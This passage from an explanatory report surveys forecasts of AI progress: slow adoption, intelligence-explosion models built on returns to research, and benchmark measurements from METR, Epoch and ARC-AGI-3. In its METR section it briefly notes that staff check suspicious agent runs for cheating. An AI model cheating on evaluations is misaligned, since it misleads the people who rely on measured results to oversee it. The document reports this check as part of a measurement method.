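Narayanan and his fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor make a different case for gradual change in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They argue that AI can change the economy only as people and organisations put it to use, which takes years or decades because they have to redesign jobs, train staff, satisfy regulators and learn which systems they can trust. The economic effects will therefore be gradual even if AI's abilities improve suddenly in the laboratory. Genewein and colleagues describe an outcome in which AI has profound effects, but ones that are no larger than those of the internet or smartphones and that arrive slowly enough for societies to adapt.

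This answers the claim that AI will affect the economy suddenly. It doesn't address whether a new system will be far ahead of the trend, or how quickly a company could go from human-level AI to something much more capable.

Yudkowsky largely agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that institutions are slow. They expect slow adoption to slow AI's effects, but he thinks it means the world will look normal until it is too late. The three disagree about whether people will still be able to decide how to use AI.

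One reply to the argument that adoption is slow is that AI companies don't have to wait for anyone else to adopt their products. Anthropic reports that AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of its approved code in January 2025 and more than 80% in May 2026. These figures are weak evidence of how quickly hospitals or banks will adopt AI. But if AI companies speed up their research, a hospital could spend three years preparing for one generation of AI and find that a far more capable one has arrived.

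Narayanan and Kapoor would have to reconsider if hospitals, courts or grid operators began handing critical decisions to new AI systems within months of their release. A rise of several percentage points in national productivity growth within a few years would also count against their view. Slow adoption supports their view of the economy, but it can't settle their disagreement with Yudkowsky, because he expects it too.

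### Self-improvement as a question for measurement

In September 2026, Good's argument gained prominent supporters with a paper by Chan and colleagues. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. It concentrates on software because a better AI can start doing research almost immediately, while new chips and data centres take years to build.

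Whether better software can keep the process going depends on the returns to research effort. This number compares how fast the AI workforce grows with how fast research gets harder, once AI does all the research. Progress accelerates if the number is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If returns stayed that high and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would be ten times faster after about a year and a half.

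The estimates are uncertain. In two of the three areas, the 90% range extends below 1, so it includes outcomes with no explosion. The estimates also come from a period when computing power was growing rapidly, so some of the gains attributed to better software may have come from more hardware, which would make the estimates too high. But most such estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, which could make them too low.

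A shortage of computing power could also stop an explosion, because researchers need it to test their ideas. The limited evidence suggests that software alone could not cause one if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Researchers can already predict some results for large systems from very small ones, but nobody knows how far such predictions can be extended. There is also little direct evidence on which research tasks will be hard to automate or how much long training runs will delay progress.

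Chan and colleagues conclude that there is "a coherent pathway" to an intelligence explosion. They say productivity gains from AI have not yet reached the level needed to trigger one, though newer systems are probably getting close. This is a much weaker claim than Good's, and about as much as the evidence supports. The AI Futures Project goes further in the title of its November 2026 update, which announces that the explosion looks likely to happen in 2027 after all. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists the update among its references.

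Besides self-improvement, Genewein and colleagues describe three routes by which AI could advance beyond human level: more computing power, a new kind of design, and large groups of AI systems working together. They estimate that better chips, more spending and more efficient algorithms together multiply the effective computing power available for AI by about ten each year. This smooth growth could lead to slow or extremely fast progress, depending on how AI's abilities scale with computing power. If each equal gain in ability requires ten times as much effective computing power, ability rises by one such step a year, but if ability grows in proportion to computing power, it rises tenfold a year.

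Genewein and colleagues regard sustained runaway growth as a strong assumption, because obstacles usually slow such growth long before it approaches infinity. Nobody knows when obstacles would slow the growth of AI research.

They also describe how AI could change the world gradually even if the best systems stop improving. If the computing cost of a fixed task keeps falling fourfold a year, work that needs $1 billion of computing today will cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. This is the same kind of forecast as the one for solar modules, but it is based on a much shorter record.

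Better data could settle some of the dispute over self-improvement. A software explosion would seem less likely if useful experiments needed ever more computing power, or if the rate of algorithmic progress stayed flat while AI took over the remaining research. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report on both, and on how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and AI labour. Most of this information is available only to the companies, and even with full access, outside forecasters would have no agreed test for when an explosion had begun.

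## Models of AI speeding up its own research

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use a calculation to address the dispute over self-improving AI in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They assume that AI can do every part of AI research and that the stock of computer chips stays fixed, so any further progress must come from better software.

### The returns parameter

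Eth and Davidson start with a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is efficient enough for the same chips to run two researchers, which together write two papers a month. If the next doubling of efficiency takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress fizzles out. If the second and third doublings need only 3 and 4.5 papers, they take 1.5 months and just over one month. If that second pattern continued forever, it would produce an infinite number of AI researchers eight months after the start.

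Improvements get harder to find in both cases. But each doubling of efficiency also doubles the workforce, so progress speeds up as long as the next doubling needs less than twice as much research as the last. Forecasters express this with the returns parameter, r, which is the number of times software output doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software output is the amount of research work AI can do on a given set of chips. r is about 0.63 in the example where progress slows and about 1.7 in the other.

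If S is software output and Z is all the research done so far, then

S = k × Z^r

where k is a constant. This has the same form as Wright's law, with research effort in place of cumulative production. The cost of a solar module halves about 0.38 times for each doubling of production, and nothing special happens at an exponent of 1, because solar modules don't manufacture more solar modules. When AI does the research, though, S determines how fast Z grows. The percentage growth rate of Z is then proportional to Z^r divided by Z, or Z^(r−1). It rises as research accumulates if r is above 1, stays constant if r is exactly 1, and falls if r is below 1.

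Software progress can be fast even while it is slowing down. If software's first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, but software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. If r is 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the one before, so the second takes 19 days and the fourth takes less than eight.

### Estimates for AI software

Forecasters can estimate r before AI does any research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. The research group Epoch AI did this for image recognition and got a central estimate of 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for related fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing systems need, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson made a cruder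 estimate of 4 for algorithms in general, based on efficiency gains of 28% a year and growth of about 7% a year in the number of programmers and computer science graduates.

They then adjusted the estimates by judgement, because most of the data cover the cost of training a system to a fixed standard and leave out new abilities and improvements made after training. They thought including each of these might raise r by up to a factor of two, and their best guess was roughly 1 to 4. Holding the number of chips fixed lowered this to roughly 0.5 to 2, a range that includes both a fizzle and an explosion.

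They made that reduction to allow for the most important objection to the calculation, which is that past progress relied partly on having more computing power for experiments every year. Researchers may also have found easy improvements each time they moved to a larger scale, which they couldn't keep doing with a fixed number of chips.

Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so a fixed number of chips can run more experiments. Small experiments can also replace some large ones, as when OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. Some improvements, such as better prompts and tools for a finished model, hardly need large experiments.

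Economists can use the elasticity of substitution to estimate how well extra researchers make up for scarce computing power. Extra researchers are useless without more computing power if the value is near zero, but can largely replace it if the value is well above 1. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu found support for both possibilities, estimating 2.58 when they counted all the computing power used for research, but about zero when they counted the power needed for experiments on the scale of the largest models.

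Long training runs are another obstacle. Eth and Davidson suggest that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to train faster. If training became 30 times more efficient, developers could cut a run to a third of its length and still train the equivalent of a system ten times larger. Eth and Davidson expect training time to delay an explosion rather than prevent it, but that requires each run to be shorter than the last.

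### Capability and efficiency

In a model with a single measure of software output, enough weak researchers can substitute for a strong one. This implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) finds this implausible and divides AI progress into two parts.

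Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much research output AI produces per unit of computing power on the tasks it can do. These definitions differ from ordinary usage, because an AI that could already write adequate code and starts writing better code counts as more efficient rather than more capable.

Research needs all of its tasks, so progress on some can't fully make up for lack of progress on others. Under Tadepalli's formula and his central assumption about how well tasks substitute for one another, AI that could do half the tasks could raise research output to at most about six times what the human staff would produce alone. That limit applies even with unlimited computing power, because people still have to do the other half, so efficiency alone can't sustain an explosion in research output. If AI could do 90% of the tasks, the limit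 would be about 370 times.

Capability alone also fails, because when AI learns to do more tasks, the same computing power has to cover all of them and the AI workforce doesn't grow. If that workforce is equivalent to nine people per human researcher, total output can't exceed ten times the human level, even when AI can do nearly everything.

Tadepalli calculates a return for each part. The efficiency return is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles, much like r in the earlier work. The capability return is the number of times the limit set by the remaining human tasks doubles for the same increase in research. Without extra chips or people, progress keeps accelerating only if both returns are above 1. In the long run, the smaller return determines how fast progress is.

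### Where the two returns come from

The efficiency return is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli estimates that AI becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while the number of staff at leading AI companies grows about 2.4-fold. Converted to continuous growth rates, these give a return of 0.92 divided by 0.86, or 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52. By this estimate, each doubling of research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the factor of 2 needed for sustained growth.

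The 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates. Half the weight goes to an estimate of 1.17, based on the fall in the computing cost of reaching a fixed score on graduate-level science questions. The other half is split equally among estimates based on the cost of training language models (0.99), the cost of training image recognition systems (0.92), and a study of improvements that work equally well at any scale (0.09). Leaving out the 0.09 estimate would raise the efficiency return from 1.07 to about 1.26.

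Changing the measure of research effort can move the result by as much or more. If experiments count as an input along with staff, research effort has grown faster and the return falls to 0.8. Across the whole sector, research and engineering staff have grown by only about 23% a year, which would put the return above 4. Tadepalli has reason to focus on the leading companies, since they produce the systems he is trying to forecast. But the choice of measure is a judgement, and it determines whether the estimate is above or below 1.

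To estimate the capability return, he starts from METR's time horizon in coding, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46% of that growth to software and the rest to computing power. He then converts longer horizons into a larger share of research tasks that AI can do. Nobody has published a list of those tasks and how long they take, so he uses the lengths of METR's test tasks. He finds that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. This gives a capability return of 3.45, with a 95% range of 0.60 to 8.22.

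The 60% comes from a curve fitted to 15 tasks longer than four hours, the longest of which took 18.5 hours. Research projects can last for months, so the method extends the curve far beyond its data. If the fit includes all tasks longer than one hour, AI takes over only about 30% of the remaining work with each doubling. The capability return would then be about 1.4, which is still enough to keep the central estimate above 1. Bringing that estimate below 1 would take more than one unfavourable assumption.

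### Half of the simulations

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, each with a different combination of plausible inputs.

| Returns above 1 | Share of simulations |
| --- | --- |
| Both, so an explosion occurs | 49% |
| Capability only | 37% |
| Efficiency only | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

The 49% is the share of simulations in which an explosion occurs, given ranges he chose to cover the published evidence. He warns that it is not the probability of an explosion. The inputs are too poor for a precise probability, and the model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments.

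The speed of efficiency progress matters most to whether an explosion occurs in the model. An explosion occurs in 85% of the fifth of simulations where efficiency improves fastest and in none of the fifth where it improves most slowly. Learning this rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for learning all the other inputs together. The efficiency return is also the smaller of the two returns in 80% of simulations. Tadepalli trusts this result more than the 49%.

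The cost of running AI at a fixed level of performance is therefore unusually important. Forecasters often pay more attention to what the newest systems can do, which in this model is less likely to hold progress back.

### An explosion that takes 21 years

In these models, "explosion" means that progress keeps accelerating. How soon anyone would notice depends on how far the smaller return exceeds 1 and how fast progress is at the start.

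Tadepalli's equations include a parameter, β, for how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances. The level of technology has no natural unit, so one can choose units in which β is 1 and the level tracks cumulative research. In the long run, each doubling then takes 2^−(r−1) times as long as the one before, where r is the smaller of the two returns. The table assumes the first doubling takes 12 months and this long-run ratio applies from the start.

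| r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings | Unlimited doublings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 12.1 months | 12.8 months | 10.3 years | Never |
| 1.07 | 11.4 months | 7.8 months | 8.1 years | 21 years |
| 1.5 | 8.5 months | 16 days | 3.3 years | 3.4 years |
| 2 | 6 months | 17 hours | 2 years | 2 years |

This is an illustration, not a forecast. In reality, people would still be doing much of the research at the start, and the acceleration might be weaker or stronger than its long-run rate. Physical limits would also stop progress long before it became infinite.

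At r = 1.07, the central estimate, the explosion would look like ordinary exponential growth for years. The median of the smaller return across the simulations is 0.99, which is too low to count as an explosion. Ten doublings, a thousandfold increase, take 8.1 years at 1.07 and 10.3 years at 0.99, so an observer with a few years of noisy data would struggle to distinguish the two cases. At r = 2, the same increase takes two years, and most of it happens in the last few months.

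The length of the first doubling matters just as much. If it takes one month instead of 12, every time in the table shrinks by a factor of 12, and the 21 years become 21 months. Eth and Davidson guess that full automation might quickly cut software's doubling time to a month or two, because AI companies could run the equivalent of a huge research staff. Progress could then be sudden even if r were barely above 1, or below it. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) models this initial speed-up along with the returns to research and the distance to the limits of software. It estimates a 60% chance that an explosion would fit more than three years' worth of AI progress, at the current pace, into one year.

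The last column of the table depends on doublings that take hours, then seconds, then no time at all. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord shows that growth can't reach infinity by a fixed date unless the time each trip round the feedback loop takes falls rapidly towards zero. If no doubling could take less than three months, roughly the length of a long training run, ten doublings at r = 2 would take three and a half years instead of two. Progress would never reach infinity, but cumulative research would still be growing 16-fold a year.

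In the usual equations, technology reaches infinity in a finite time because its level is raised to a fixed power. Ord instead multiplies the level by its own logarithm, which keeps growth faster than exponential but always finite. Growth could follow this pattern if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the number of researchers grew. He considers this a narrow possibility on its own, but the limit on how fast the loop can run makes it much more relevant.

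### Is the loop strong enough today?

Tadepalli's condition applies to the long run, when AI does most of the research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) instead ask whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself now. In the loop they study, better algorithms make AI more capable, which makes research more productive, which leads to better algorithms.

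Each link has an elasticity, the percentage change in its output when its input rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities gives the strength of the loop. In the main condition, one factor is the return to research, r, and the other two measure how much AI helps researchers and how much AI improves with better algorithms. If r were 1.5 and the other two factors multiplied to 0.5, the loop would have a strength of 0.75 and progress could not keep accelerating by itself. An r above 1 is therefore not enough to sustain acceleration while AI contributes only part of the research.

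Cunningham and colleagues measure AI's abilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. They calculate that acceleration becomes self-sustaining if a one-point rise in the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them imply a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents came out. That figure has been rising, and the paper does not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

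In a 2026 note for METR, two of its authors, Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, called the calibration of an earlier version "very loose" and described it as a first draft. They were most uncertain about how much the discovery of better algorithms would speed up as AI became more capable. They listed several possible bottlenecks but did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

The two sets of results are compatible. The loop may be too weak now because people still do essential parts of the work, but the returns could be high enough for progress to accelerate once AI takes over those parts. The 9% figure is more useful for judging whether an explosion has begun, and the 1.07 figure is more useful for judging whether one could last.

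An acceleration could also be real but temporary. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces the computing power for that process to zero, the total falls by only half. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making code run faster, and less with choosing the basic design of a model. Such a spurt might hardly affect the rest of the economy, because getting better at improving algorithms does not necessarily make AI better at other work.

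The paper also describes a loop in which more capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data. Eth and Davidson and Tadepalli exclude that loop by holding the number of chips fixed. AI companies would probably keep buying chips, so a slower explosion could happen even if software alone could not cause one.

### Coding first, then research taste

The AI Futures Project models the path from today's systems to superintelligence. In the December 2025 version of the model, AI first automates coding. It then matches the best human researchers in "research taste", meaning skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. In the last stage, AI does all the research and improves until it nears the limits of intelligence.

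Research taste matters so much because computing power for experiments is scarce in the model. Once code is easy to produce, writing more of it adds little, since there aren't enough chips to test it all. A researcher with better taste gets more out of each experiment. The fastest takeoffs in the simulations usually involve a "taste-only singularity", in which improvements in taste alone make each doubling of AI's abilities quicker than the last. This happens if taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. The simulations range from a takeoff lasting months to one that stalls until companies add more computing power.

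Tadepalli's model largely leaves out the gains from AI becoming better than the best people at choosing experiments. It treats such AI only as more efficient at that task, and it always leaves people some share of the work, so it can't describe fully automated research. The AI Futures Project has to estimate how quickly this skill, or "taste", improves, which is much harder to measure than the cost of running a model.

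The model's dates depend heavily on whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the one before, and by how much. Later doublings might be easier if the skills needed for a month-long task were mostly enough for a year-long one. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing the parameter for this effect can move the date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. The note argues that the time horizon is too poorly defined to settle the parameter's value, and recommends more direct measures, such as how much AI speeds up researchers' work.

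The choice of equations also makes a large difference. The AI Futures Project moved its median date for fully automated coding three to five years later when it replaced its earlier model, and says that better modelling changed its views more than new data did. Davidson's older model gave a date of 2040 for AGI with his original settings. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed, and updated inputs give medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

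### Measured inputs and guesses

The models combine figures of very different quality.

| Input | Where the figure comes from | How uncertain it is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Growth of staff at AI companies | Headcounts, which include people who aren't researchers | Two- to threefold a year |
| Time horizon in coding | METR's tests | Doubling every 107 to 161 days since 2023 |
| Growth of AI efficiency | Prices, training costs and reruns of old methods | Central estimates differ more than tenfold |
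| How well AI labour replaces human labour in research | Borrowed from models of the wider economy | No direct estimate |
| Time horizon needed to replace a coding staff | Forecasters' judgement | No AI has yet reached the milestone |
| Computing power used to run AI researchers | Companies have published no data | Unknown |

A growth model combines several estimates, often from different periods, whereas a price forecast extends a single series. For example, Tadepalli divides efficiency gains that partly date from 2012 by staff growth since late 2022. His 95% ranges reflect uncertainty about the inputs but, unlike error bars based on hindcasts, don't allow for the equations being wrong.

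The models also forecast conditions that differ from those that produced their data. The estimates of r come from years when people did nearly all the research and had more chips every year, but the forecasts are for a time when AI does the research and, in the software-only models, the number of chips stays the same. The growth models estimate how hard research is from past data and assume it stays much the same when machines do the research.

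Researchers could still test part of the calculation with hindcasts. For example, they could estimate r from data up to 2022 and use the later growth of research staff to predict how efficient AI would be by now. An accurate prediction would support the assumption about how quickly ideas get harder to find. It would provide little evidence about the feedback, because AI did only a small share of research in those years.

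Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, find suggestive but highly uncertain evidence that returns are high enough for an explosion. Their central estimate of r for language models is 1.89, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21. But they think the data are weak and the models misspecified, and they would rather run targeted experiments than keep refining estimates from historical data. One reader of the post doubted this approach and proposed studying the tasks AI would have to take over, and whether current methods are overcoming obstacles such as learning on the job. Sarma and colleagues want outsiders to test influential takeoff models as severely as scientists test climate models, and to compare the models' predictions with events as they happen.

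## Measurements of current AI systems

The best score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions, rose from 0.50% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September. Over the same six months, the much broader Epoch Capabilities Index rose at about the same pace as it had since 2024. Whether AI progress looks sudden or ordinary over this period therefore depends on which measurement is used. Growth models take their inputs from measurements like these, so forecasters need to know why the two differ so much.

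### How METR measures the time horizon

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon as a way to express AI ability in human terms. METR starts by timing people. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of its tasks. It then takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. For tasks without reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or times from quality checks. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and staff check suspicious runs for cheating. METR fits a curve to the results:

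p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance that the agent completes a task, t is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. It describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people.

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and estimated the horizons of 14 models again.

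| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |

METR corrected a statistical mistake in March, which lowered the time horizons for recent models by up to 20%. METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, at about 12 hours and that of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. When it added Mythos to its running record, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The January task collection had 31 tasks of eight hours or longer. METR had timed people on only five of them, and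 the times for the other 26 are estimates.

The estimated doubling time depends on the start date. The horizon doubled about every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, every 131 days from 2023 (with a 95% range of 107 to 161), and every 89 days from 2024. Over a year, those rates multiply the horizon by about 3.6, 7 and 17. The estimate also depends on the tasks used, and the older task collection gave 165 days rather than 131 for the period since 2023.

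METR treats the human times as exact, which is another source of error. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the LessWrong writer ErnestScribbler allowed for failed human attempts and for averages that rest on only a few people. Counting the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A factor of 2.3 in the horizon is 1.2 doublings, so it would shift a forecast that extends the trend by only about five months at the 131-day rate.

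Doublings of the time horizon may not all be equally hard, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated that the difficulty of METR's tasks for AI hardly rises as the time they take people goes from 2 to 30 minutes, and then climbs steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

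The best models crossed that easy stretch during 2024 and early 2025, which probably explains part of the fast trend since 2024. It can't explain all of it, because the increase from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour to Claude Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours came well past that stretch and took nine months, or one doubling every 113 days. That rate is based on only two models, both with wide error ranges.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

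METR's method needs a human time, measured or estimated, for every task. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* uses existing tests instead, and puts models on one scale even if they haven't all taken the same ones. It relies on an equation much like METR's:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the test, and a is how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. Epoch estimates all three from the whole table of results. Models tested on both an old test and a new one link the two, so the index can still measure capability after the best models get nearly everything right on the old test.

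Epoch's scores use arbitrary units. GPT-5 scored 150, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 167. That is a gain of 17 points in 13 months, or about 16 a year. Epoch puts the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year, so 2026 looks ordinary by this measure. An earlier change of pace is clearer, as Epoch found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before.

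In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the time horizon at 80% success. At 14 to 16 points a year, the horizon would double about three times a year, close to METR's rate since 2023.

Both measures lean toward tasks whose answers a computer can check. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the three metrics that showed a speed-up were concentrated in programming and mathematics. Companies can train models on such problems by rewarding correct results, a method called reinforcement learning. Epoch warns that progress in other abilities may not have sped up as much.

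A steady rise in the index also doesn't show that ability itself is rising steadily. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that one degree Celsius is always the same amount of extra heat, but nobody has a scale on which one point is always the same amount of extra AI ability. The index can rank models fairly well, but it is much less clear whether the gap between 150 and 167 is bigger than the gap between 133 and 150. Any claim that progress is exponential or slowing down depends on comparing gaps like these.

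### ARC-AGI-3 and its two scores

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, reports that people can solve all of the test's environments. The best AI score when the test launched in March 2026 was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% on 24 July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September.

Those scores look like a sudden breakthrough when expressed as percentages, but like nearly constant growth when expressed as odds, meaning the percentage scored divided by the percentage missed. The odds rose about 86-fold in the four months to July, or roughly threefold a month, and 3.9-fold in the next six weeks, or a little under threefold a month. Three results from two companies are too few to establish a trend, and tripling every month would still be extremely fast. But on any test with an S-shaped score curve, steady improvement produces a sharp rise in the percentage once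 models become good enough to start solving it.

The ARC-AGI-3 record can't count as a discontinuity in AI Impacts' sense either. The test was new in March, so there was no earlier trend for a model to jump ahead of.

GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on the same day because the test was run with two different harnesses. A harness is the software that presents a test to a model and passes back its moves. The 62.7% comes from the foundation's Standard harness, which tests every company's models in the same way. The 99.9% comes from its Provider Adapter harness, which let the model use OpenAI's features for managing information during long tasks. Comparing March's 0.50% with 99.9% therefore combines the effect of six months of model improvements with the effect of a change in test conditions. The higher score is still useful for judging what OpenAI's complete system can do.

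### From single steps to whole tasks

Suppose a task has 32 steps and one mistake ruins it. An AI that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete the task about 0.1% of the time (0.8^32). At 95% per step it succeeds 19% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 72% of the time. A researcher who scored only finished tasks would therefore see success jump from almost zero to 72%, even though accuracy on single steps rose modestly, from 80% to 99%.

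This arithmetic also suggests how a time horizon could keep doubling. An AI has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake if it is 99% reliable per step, and 138 steps if it is 99.5% reliable. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task the AI can complete, so errors that fall by a constant percentage each year would produce exponential growth in the horizon. METR observed in 2025 that agents often had more trouble stringing actions together than performing single steps.

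Real agents don't fail entirely at random, however. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. If its failures were all random, it would have had mixed results on nearly all of these tasks. Some tasks must need skills the model lacks. An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes can also do better than the multiplication implies.

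The same arithmetic was behind a dispute over "emergent" abilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected tasks, including arithmetic, on which small language models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. It defined an ability as emergent if nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from smaller models. These results seemed to support the claim that AI could become far more capable with little warning.

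In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo found that more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules, one of which gives no credit unless the answer matches exactly. When they gave partial credit for arithmetic answers with some digits right, the sudden jumps in performance turned into fairly smooth curves. They also produced apparent emergence in image-recognition networks by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

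Their reply weakens the case that bigger models acquire abilities in sudden jumps. It is less useful to a forecaster who cares about finished work, because a customer who needs all 32 steps gains little from an AI that gets 80% of them right. Smooth progress on the steps gives useful warning only if someone is already measuring them and knows how reliable they have to be.

The required success rate affects a measured time horizon as much as the scoring rule does. Bengio, Clare and colleagues reported in the second *International AI Safety Report* (February 2026) that agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. METR had just put Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at more than five hours. Most of the difference is probably because METR's figure is for a 50% chance of success rather than reliable success. Bengio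 and colleagues describe current abilities as "jagged", with failures on simple tasks alongside expert results on hard ones. They think progress could plausibly slow, continue at the current rate or accelerate dramatically by 2030.

### One exponential or several plateaus

A series of separate advances, each of which eventually runs out, can look like one exponential. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's data fit this pattern about as well as they fit METR's own trend. Their main model is

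h = γ₁ × b × (1 + γ₂ × r)

where h is the time horizon, b is the ability of the basic language model and r is the contribution of training it to reason step by step before answering. Both b and r follow S-curves over time, r counts only for models with that training, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants.

Multiplying the two components, basic ability and reasoning, produces the exponential growth. Each follows an S-curve, which is nearly exponential early on, and the product of two exponentials is a faster exponential. When one component levels off, the product keeps growing more slowly until the other levels off too. Ge and colleagues estimate that growth in basic ability began to slow in November 2024, just after the first reasoning model came out, and that growth from reasoning would begin to slow in June 2026. They expect a plateau unless there is a new breakthrough.

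They also fitted a single S-curve directly to the horizons, with a midpoint of 6 June 2025. An S-curve is at half its final height at the midpoint, and the best models in their data around that date had horizons of roughly 95 to 110 minutes, so the curve should level off a little above three hours. Within six months, METR measured Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours on the same tasks, though with a very wide range, and by the following spring it measured Mythos at 16 hours or more.

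That single S-curve fitted the data far better than the other models in the paper. Its average squared error was 27, compared with 204 for the two-part model and 340 for METR's exponential. Nordhaus's law of technology costs also fitted the past well and forecast badly. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison isn't fair, because they tested the models on the data used to fit them and METR's curve minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon rather than in minutes. An error measured in minutes mostly reflects the last few AI systems, because the early ones had such short horizons that missing them completely would add almost nothing to the error.

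The two-part model's forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then falls below it. METR's original trend, starting from 173 minutes in November 2025 and doubling every seven months, reaches about six hours by July. Mythos had already passed that by a wide margin. METR's change of tasks explains only a little of the gap, since it raised the estimates for GPT-5 by 55% and for Claude Opus 4.5 by 11%. Progress was faster than both forecasts predicted, which counts against a plateau in mid-2026 but doesn't rule out a later one.

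METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that METR had added much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

The idea of separate components has held up better than the forecast. OpenAI has published a history of its base models' perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, describes little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then a large improvement that began with GPT-5.3. This roughly matches the plateau in basic ability that Ge and colleagues inferred, during which progress came from reasoning. But basic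 ability then began improving again, which their model allows only after a breakthrough. Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is partly an artefact of how OpenAI measured perplexity, and OpenAI admits that it tested the models on a small amount of text.

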